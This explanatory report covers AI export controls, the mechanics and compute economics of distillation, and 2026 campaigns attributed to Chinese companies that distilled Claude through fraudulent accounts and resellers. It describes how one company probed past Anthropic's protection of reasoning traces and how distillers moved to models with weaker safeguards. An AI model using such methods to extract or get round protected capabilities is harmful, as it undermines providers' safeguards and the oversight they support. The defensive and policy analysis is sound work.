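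Others defend open weights on grounds of competition. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun accused OpenAI and other companies of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would benefit them. Verdict's *will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?* quotes his view that AI systems will come to hold all human knowledge and culture, so everybody should be able to contribute to them. Meta was publishing its own Llama models at the time and had a commercial interest in how open weights were regulated.

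The letter to Anthropic strengthened the resilience argument, because customers who have downloaded a model do not risk suddenly being cut off. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

Opponents of restriction also point to the alternatives available to users. Josep Bori, an analyst at GlobalData, doubted in 2024 that controls on closed models alone would achieve much while other developers were giving weights away. The supply of alternatives has grown since then, and by mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many models. An American ban on publishing weights would probably send many of these users to Chinese developers or to Mistral. China's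 draft weakens this argument a little, because it could reduce the supply of the strongest Chinese models.

The argument that export controls achieve little when similar models are already available is strong for general abilities such as writing software, which many open models have. Restricting models with these abilities would burden researchers and small companies and deny an attacker very little. The argument is much weaker for a dangerous ability that only one or two developers' models have. Delaying publication of those models' weights gives defenders time to prepare, even if an equivalent open model appears six months later.

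The bureau's reasons for exempting open weights have weakened. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models, yet its pretraining used only about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the American control began. If open models become dangerous while using so little compute, that threshold will not identify them.

### Whom a licence can reach

A licence requirement works best when one company holds the weights. Anthropic controlled all access to Fable and Mythos, so a single letter from the government was enough to take both models out of use worldwide. The government knew whom to contact, and the company had much to lose by disobeying.

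When only a few licensed operators hold the weights, the government still knows who they are and where the copies are kept. The Diffusion Rule would have required independent assessors to certify the security of approved data centres every year, and an operator that broke the conditions could have lost its approval and its supply of chips. But each licence adds another site to guard. If a copy leaks, investigators may struggle to prove which operator it came from, because all the copies are identical.

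Publication removes most of these options. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and nobody has a list of who holds them. US export rules also exempt software that its owner has made widely available. A government can fine a publisher within its jurisdiction, but it cannot recover the downloaded copies. The last useful time to require a licence is just before publication, while one identifiable company still controls the weights. China's draft would apply at that point, but the American rule deliberately did not.

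An American restriction on Chinese open-weight models would come after the weights had been published. Moonshot AI answers to the Chinese government, and copies of its published models are already on servers in the United States. Export law is also a poor fit because the models are coming into the country. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions an executive order on information technology from foreign adversaries, which would be a more natural basis because it was designed for imports. But the emergency powers law behind the order bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's publisher or users might argue that downloadable weights qualify.

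Such a restriction would mostly bind organisations that the government can find, such as federal agencies, cloud companies, websites that host models and large businesses. It could greatly reduce ordinary use in the United States. A criminal who had saved a copy could ignore it, and a criminal in another country would not be subject to it.

The government would also have to decide when a modified Chinese model stops being Chinese. Qwen is the starting point for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, as well as for national projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Diffusion Rule used a number of operations to limit how much further training a published model could receive before the result needed a licence. An import rule would need a similar cutoff, and officials might have no reliable way to tell from a model's weights which side of it the model was on.

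## How distillation transfers capability, and how much compute it saves

Distillation lets a developer reproduce much of what a teacher model does without holding its weights. The student model can learn from the teacher's probabilities, text or grades. Each gives the student a different amount of information and requires a different kind of access to the teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

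Before a language model writes a token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training shows the model only which token came next, while a teacher model's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were. For example, after the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%. A student model trained on these probabilities learns the answer and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

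Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the following loss:

loss = −τ² × Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary. The teacher gives that token the probability p(a), and the student gives it q(a). Each model computes its probabilities from raw scores, or logits, after dividing them by the temperature τ. For the teacher, whose logit for token *a* is z(a), the formula is:

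p(a) = exp(z(a) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z(b) ÷ τ)

The sum runs over all tokens *b*. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 turns 90%, 7% and 3% into about 68%, 19% and 12%, so the less likely tokens have more influence on training. Higher temperatures also weaken the training signal by a factor of τ², and the τ² at the front of the loss offsets this.

At a temperature of 1, a student that gave the three cities 50%, 30% and 20% would have a loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest, at 0.39, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often add the ordinary next-token loss to this one. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, used the teacher's probabilities alone and set the temperature to 1 because that produced the best students.

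The method needs many probabilities from the teacher. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so a Qwen3 teacher produces that many probabilities for each token of training text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that paid interfaces do not expose these probabilities. The student's developer therefore needs the teacher's weights or its owner's cooperation. Companies that distil their own models have the weights, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

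### Training on the teacher's text

An outsider can instead collect a teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them token by token, as if a person had written them. This method needs only text, so it works through a paid interface. Lambert says this is what people now usually mean by distillation, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name.

Text carries less information per token than the full probabilities do, but the developer can choose which text to use. To prepare training data for its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It also removed answers whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. The most valuable part of such an answer is the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its conclusion, because it shows the student how to reach it. Providers of closed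 models often hide or summarise these traces for that reason.

Distillation can improve a model's reasoning with a small amount of text. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, trained a base model on fewer than 920 examples. The resulting student reasoned better than the original model and better than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. It used more logical connectors, tried more approaches and monitored its own work more often. So few examples could hardly teach a model mathematics. They probably taught it to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. If so, distillation needs this little compute only because someone has already spent the compute to train a good base model.

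### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that reads only the teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer itself, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Training usually reduces the reverse KL divergence, which for each position is:

Σ q(a) × log(q(a) ÷ p(a))

This number is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

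Developers often combine the two approaches. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student model was first trained on 20,000 solutions from a teacher model. The student then generated four responses to each of 50,000 further prompts, and the teacher graded them token by token.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades each token of the student's answer. This gives the student far more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, which typically gives one reward for a whole answer. For a 5,000-token answer, the teacher provides 5,000 signals instead of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses this difference to explain why on-policy distillation needs less compute.

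The student still has to generate its attempts, which takes most of the time. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured 868 seconds per training step with a single 4-billion-parameter teacher. Using three scoring models, one of them twice as large, raised the time by only 20%.

Token-by-token grading requires the teacher's probabilities, and so in practice its weights. A developer using a paid interface can instead ask the teacher to score whole answers and use the scores as rewards. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading. Lambert doubts that the scores fed directly into a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was widely distributed.

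| Form of distillation | What the teacher must provide | Possible through a paid interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | No, it needs the weights |
| Training on text | Written answers, ideally with reasoning traces | Yes, although providers may hide the traces |
| Grading each token of the student's attempts | Probabilities for text the student wrote | No, it needs the weights |
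| Grading whole attempts | A score or written judgement | Yes |

### Measured savings

Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. They took an 8-billion-parameter student model that had already learned from text generated by its teachers, then trained it further with each method separately, using only mathematics and coding problems. In the results below, AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.

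| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 score | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 score | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench score | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better student than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the GPU hours. The team also argued that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation, but didn't change with reinforcement learning. However, that year's AIME has 30 questions, so the rise is only one question.

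The GPU hours cover only this final stage, not the training of the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model, or the student's pretraining on 36 trillion tokens. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* that this pretraining would take about 1.26 million hours on H100 chips. If the Qwen team's chips were similar, reinforcement learning would have added about 1.4% to the pretraining compute, and distillation about 0.14%. A tenfold saving at this stage would therefore lower the student's total compute by little more than 1%.

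DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Its dataset held 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on this data for one pass takes about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The student's base model, from the Qwen2.5 family, had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took some 4,000 times as much compute. R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so generating 4.3 billion tokens took roughly another 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus the compute used for answers that DeepSeek discarded.

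The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, against 79.8 for R1. DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a model of that size, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled students did better than the small models trained this way. The comparison leaves out R1's training and the students' pretraining.

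The older exam may overstate the student's ability. On AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had released these models, R1 scored 70.0 and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 49.6. The gap between teacher and student was 20 points, up from 7 on the older exam.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* gives the fullest accounting. With the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, its cost formula becomes:

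total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the compute used to train a student with N_S parameters on D_S tokens. The second is the compute used to run a teacher with N_T parameters over the same tokens, and the third is the compute used to train that teacher on D_T tokens. A developer who already has a teacher can drop the third term, and can also drop the second if they have stored the teacher's probabilities.

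The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students started from scratch, so their compute figures include pretraining. When the researchers also counted the compute used to train the teacher, distillation always produced a worse student than ordinary training with the same total compute. When the teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which grew with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training matched it. Once the teacher was too far ahead of the student, improving the teacher further made the student worse. These results concern pretraining on general web text, and might not hold for the short, specialised training that produced R1's students.

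Wani and colleagues at Lenovo calculate a much larger saving, with distillation of an 8-billion-parameter model over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than ordinary training. They compare the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain Qwen3-8B with the 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP needed to generate 600 million tokens with R1 and train the student on them.

But the distilled model started from the pretrained Qwen3-8B base, so its developer needed that pretraining too. Distillation added about 0.05% to the pretraining compute. The calculation also leaves out R1's training, which Wani and colleagues estimate at 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The "ordinary" Qwen3-8B was itself distilled from larger Qwen3 models.

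Two of the paper's inputs are also wrong, in opposite directions. It assumes 750 tokens per sample, about a seventh of the average DeepSeek published. It also counts all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. Correcting both raises the ratio to about 3,300. The ratio is a reasonable measure of how little compute it takes to improve an existing base model, but not of the compute needed to create a capable model.

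| Comparison | Saving | Counts the teacher's training? | Counts the student's pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | About 10 times fewer GPU hours than reinforcement learning | No | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Better results than reinforcement learning on small models | No | No |
| *Distillation Scaling Laws* | None if the teacher needs training, some if it exists | Both ways | Yes |
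| Wani and colleagues | Over 2,000 times less compute than pretraining | No | Only for the ordinary model |

### An example at the scale of a large developer

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the two campaigns had yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. Suppose a developer uses the larger amount to train a student with 50 billion active parameters, after pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens:

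distillation: 6 × 50 billion × 400 billion = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

pretraining: 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Distillation adds roughly 1% to the compute used for pretraining. At the speed implied by SK Telecom's training plans, 512 chips would finish the distillation in five and a half days but would take more than 13 months to finish the pretraining.

The number of tokens is uncertain. If the exchanges were only as long as R1's training samples, they would hold about 88 billion tokens. Campaigns have grown since February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. On Lambert's assumptions, these would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and training the same student on the larger amount would take about an eighth as much compute as pretraining. That estimate is probably too high, because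 developers discard many outputs before training.

The teacher's owner also supplies compute. Generating a token takes a third as much compute per active parameter as training on it, so if the teacher has three times as many active parameters as the student, generating the text takes as much compute as training the student on it. The student's developer pays only for access and doesn't have to import or rent chips for this. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and thinks it is far easier to get into a banned interface than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips.

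### The dispute over how much distillation matters

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation from American models the "critical core" of AI development at six Chinese companies. The agencies say distillation shortens development and reduces spending on compute and research. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data taken from other models.

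The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a great deal of text and gain little from it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Those came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so the two models could have contributed only to later versions.

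Lambert accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training (Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for a comparable stage). But he doesn't consider distillation crucial to what the Chinese models can do. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so using them well takes further research. He also argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another company's model can't generate them for the student.

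DeepSeek's experience supports this argument. Before R1, the company trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and a required format, and showed it no worked examples of reasoning. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. A developer can therefore reach strong reasoning without a teacher's traces if it has the chips to generate millions of attempts. This evidence is inconclusive, because R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, and the US agencies allege that DeepSeek used distilled data for V3 as well.

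Human experts can also replace teacher models to some extent. A developer can pay mathematicians, programmers and scientists to write worked solutions, as American companies do, and China has plenty of such experts. This is slower and more expensive than buying answers from a model. Losing access to American models would probably delay Chinese developers and raise their costs rather than stop their progress.

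In the Qwen comparison, distillation beat reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, but the Qwen team owned the teacher and could use its probabilities to grade every token. An outsider buying text from Claude can't do that, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Lambert. The outsider could do it with an open-weight teacher, so publishing a model's weights makes the most efficient known form of distillation available to everyone. A thief who took a closed model's weights would gain the same advantage.

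Neither side has compared the same model trained with and without the copied exchanges. The agencies have the stronger case about time and money, and Lambert has the stronger case about the compute needed to match or pass the best models. Both could be right about a company that uses a teacher model to get its own model started on a new skill and then improves that skill with its own reinforcement learning.

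### What a student inherits

In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to the student learning general reasoning that it can apply to other subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing distillation and gives no figures for this finding.

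Models distilled from R1 show a similar pattern on a harmless test. About three-quarters of their training samples concerned mathematics and code, and only 1.3% came from the dataset's science and engineering category. Yet by Wani and colleagues' figures, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 30.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the version distilled from R1 scored 49.0. Answering exam questions is very different from designing a pathogen, but the result makes Anthropic's claim more plausible. It also means that a provider can't prevent a dangerous ability from being distilled just by refusing to discuss the subject.

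Other abilities transfer poorly. On Multi-IF, which tests whether a model follows instructions in several languages, R1 scored 67.7 and its 32-billion-parameter student only 31.3. The student's training samples were mostly single exchanges, and DeepSeek had warned that such data might limit R1 in longer conversations. R1 then went through another round of reinforcement learning that included general tasks, while its students learned only from the samples.

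Safeguards do not transfer when another company distils Claude without permission, according to Anthropic. A direct copy of the weights keeps the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a student learns to refuse only if its training text includes refusals or its developer trains it to. A dataset of solved programming problems would contain few refusals. Safety training can also fail to transfer when a company distils its own model. DeepSeek generated the reasoning samples for its students before the final round of reinforcement learning, in which it rewarded R1 for harmless answers.

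*Distillation Scaling Laws* warns that a student will also inherit its teacher's bias, even if the text used for distillation is unbiased. But a student can surpass its teacher, as happened in some of the study's experiments. Lambert gives the commercial example of Anthropic's Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus.

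### The compute that distillation removes

Distillation removes much of the trial and error in post-training. A student model can learn from R1's successful answers without generating the millions of attempts used to train DeepSeek's models to reason. If someone else owns the teacher model, that owner also supplies the compute to generate the training text.

A company that wants its own large model still has to pretrain the base, even if it uses distillation. Pretraining accounts for about 99% of the total compute in the 50-billion-parameter example, so chip controls continue to limit such a company. They also limit how far it can improve the model beyond its teacher, since that takes reinforcement learning on its own hardware. As leading developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, a competitor can avoid less of their work by copying text.

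Someone who can download a base model can skip pretraining, because another company has already done it. At the same speed per chip as before, eight chips could train the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's samples in about two and a half days. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same data would take only about one and a half times as many FLOP, though it would need many more chips to hold its weights. Training runs of this size are thousands of times smaller than the EU's threshold, and restrictions on large clusters would hardly affect them. Distillation can also reduce the hardware needed to run a model afterwards, because a small student that has learned a large teacher's skill can perform it on fewer chips.

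## Attempts to stop unauthorised distillation

Chip controls do little to limit distillation, but the owner of a closed model can refuse to supply the text that a student model learns from. In 2026 American developers tried this on a large scale. Their main difficulty was distinguishing ordinary customers from competitors who were collecting training data.

The terms of use for leading models forbid customers to copy them through distillation. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Chinese competitors can reach it only through false accounts or resellers.

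### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its investigators compared internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. They found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

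OpenAI and Google made similar reports that month. According to Caixin Global (2026), OpenAI told the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil its models, and that most distillation attempts came from China and occasionally some came from Russia. Google described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, as Lawfare notes.

By September Anthropic had linked seven Chinese companies to distillation of Claude and published figures for five of them. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the length of each period.

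| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures measure traffic, and only part of it became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days, some containing customers' confidential data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The companies also shared resellers, and some accounts in Alibaba's network carried requests from DeepSeek and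 Xiaomi.

Alibaba's campaign seems to have grown after Anthropic complained about it. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic, in a 10 June letter to two US senators, counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day. Even if the September total includes all of them, that leaves at least 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day. The real growth may be smaller, because Anthropic may not have recognised some of the earlier traffic until later.

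On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies list the American models that each company used and say that the distillation campaigns began by late 2024 and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer this awareness and offer no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

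The agencies claim, among other things, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same accusation on 22 July. But because of the June export letter, Fable had been available for only two or three weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities in so short a time. Two or three weeks is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but that would not explain most of K3's development.

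The accused companies have said little. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately reply to Reuters in February. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, though a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

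Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, offered a fuller defence. He said the accusations reflect anxiety about losing technological dominance, and that distillation is common throughout the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right that it is common, but neither he nor Moonshot explained the false accounts. Anthropic later reported that SenseTime had itself bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

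### How providers defend their models

**Verifying identity.** When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which impostors had exploited most. These checks make false accounts harder to create. They don't help much when a reseller has stolen a real company's access key, because the account is genuine. Honest customers give up some privacy and may have to wait for approval.

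**Detecting linked accounts.** Individual accounts in a distillation campaign can look ordinary. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges went through almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 exchanges per account per day if all of them were active throughout. At the campaign's later peak, the average was about 860 a day, but automated programming tools can also send hundreds of requests. Providers therefore look for groups of accounts with similar payment details, coordinated timing or an immediate jump to maximum use. Anthropic tries to trace each group to an organisation so that it can ban all the accounts together, but when it banned one group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

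A detector is likely to flag some honest customers by mistake, because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 honest customers. More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts will be innocent, so the provider needs further evidence before it bans anyone.

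**Hiding or summarising reasoning traces.** Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. Anthropic encrypts the full trace and, since Fable 5.1, has restricted how new API accounts can edit the conversation before it. As a result, customers can't fully check how the model reached an answer, and software developers have less freedom in how they build on it.

One company sent more than 12,000 test requests looking for a way past Anthropic's protection of the traces. Most failed, but the company then used the few that had worked in a larger campaign. Blocking most attempts is therefore weak protection if an attacker can repeat the ones that succeed. Hiding the traces also does not protect the final answers, which the provider has to deliver to paying customers.

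**Altering outputs.** The three agencies recommend that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, for example by reasoning in less depth, taking a different correct route or varying the style. Providers would not tell suspects, because they could then switch accounts, but would inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and have no way to know. SecureWorld adds that, because the advisory is public, any heavy user may now wonder whether their answers are being altered.

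Researchers can evaluate such a defence by training two copies of the same student model, one on altered answers and one on ordinary answers. The gap between the students' test scores measures how much the defence hinders copying. Researchers also compare the teacher's scores with and without the defence to check how much it affects the quality of answers for users. A good defence greatly reduces the student's scores while barely changing the teacher's. In tests, output-based defences have become less effective when the student receives further training.

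Anthropic offers its strongest models, the Mythos models, only to selected organisations, and by September it had not observed any attempt to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Restricting access is probably the most effective defence, but it is also the hardest on ordinary users, who can't buy the model at all.

A provider can instead sell a strong model and restrict its most dangerous abilities. Fable's extra cybersecurity safeguards led Z.ai to give up trying to distil the model's cyber abilities. Z.ai employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Better safeguards at one company push some distillers towards its competitors. If a competitor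 publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Muse Glimmer model in August, distillers don't need an account.

It is hard to judge from public figures how well defences against false accounts work. Anthropic reports the campaigns it found, so an increase could mean more campaigns or better detection. A provider could test its defences more fairly by hiring a team to run a secret campaign against its own service and measuring how much text the team collected before anyone noticed.

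### What existing law covers

None of the laws that might apply to unauthorised distillation clearly covers it. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls do not cover it.

Trade-secret law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights meet this test, but a model's answers do not, because the provider sells them to anyone who pays. American law also permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, and a distiller could argue that it did this. A provider would have a better claim over its hidden reasoning traces, especially if a competitor used false identities to get them, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire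 a secret.

Breach of contract fits better because the provider does not have to prove that anything was secret. It has to show that a customer accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The customer on record may be a reseller with a false name, and a company that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted the provider's terms for them. Even if the provider wins, it may struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

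American developers would also face awkward questions in court about their own conduct. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the problem with the Chinese campaigns is more how the companies got access than the distillation itself. A law based on this distinction would target fraud rather than distillation.

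### The government's response

The White House has made a similar distinction between legitimate and covert distillation. In a memorandum to federal agencies (NSTM-4) on 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the government would share information about the campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practice with them and explore ways to hold the foreign organisations accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open AI development and covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable.

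Congress has been considering penalties since April. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply them with false accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the government would publish a list of these attackers and update its assessment every year for three years. Officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to the organisations on it. The president could also freeze a company's assets under a 1977 emergency powers law.

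Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a threat the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop. It also expects the assessments to show how much each company depends on distillation, which the public record does not establish.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Model Theft Act without objection on 22 April, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the Model Theft Act is not one of them. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance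 for distillation attacks*, reports that a separate bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence.

Critics think the Model Theft Act defines the offence too broadly. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a company could change the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, so that it does not rely only on accusations by the company's American competitors. Both changes would make the law fairer, and it would still cover the campaigns that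 Anthropic describes, if Anthropic's account is accurate.

Sanctions would also affect American businesses. Cloud companies and services that route requests between models would have to screen their customers for links to the sanctioned companies. If the president froze a Chinese developer's assets, American firms that had built products on its open-weight models could be unsure whether they were still allowed to use them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration would consider both sanctions and the Entity List. The Entity List alone might not change much, because Chinese companies already need licences for the best American chips.

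Antitrust law complicates defence against distillation in the United States. A distiller can spread its requests across several providers, so each company sees only part of the campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in the spring of 2026, but they limited what they shared because they were unsure what competitors may lawfully tell each other. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow sharing, such as lists of fraudulent accounts, after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. But courts would judge each arrangement separately, and company lawyers tend to be cautious.

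The government solved a similar problem in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress put that position into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, whose employee wrote the Just Security article, has asked for the same assurance on distillation. In September the three agencies again urged companies to share information but, as SecureWorld notes, did not say who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

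### Whether the defences slow anyone down

The best evidence that the safeguards work is a delay at Z.ai. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report ran in The Business Times. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately comment.

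These accounts fit Anthropic's observation that Z.ai gave up on Fable, but they come from anonymous sources who did not say how much of the delay the safeguards caused. GLM-5.5 is also much harder to train than its predecessor. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in late November.

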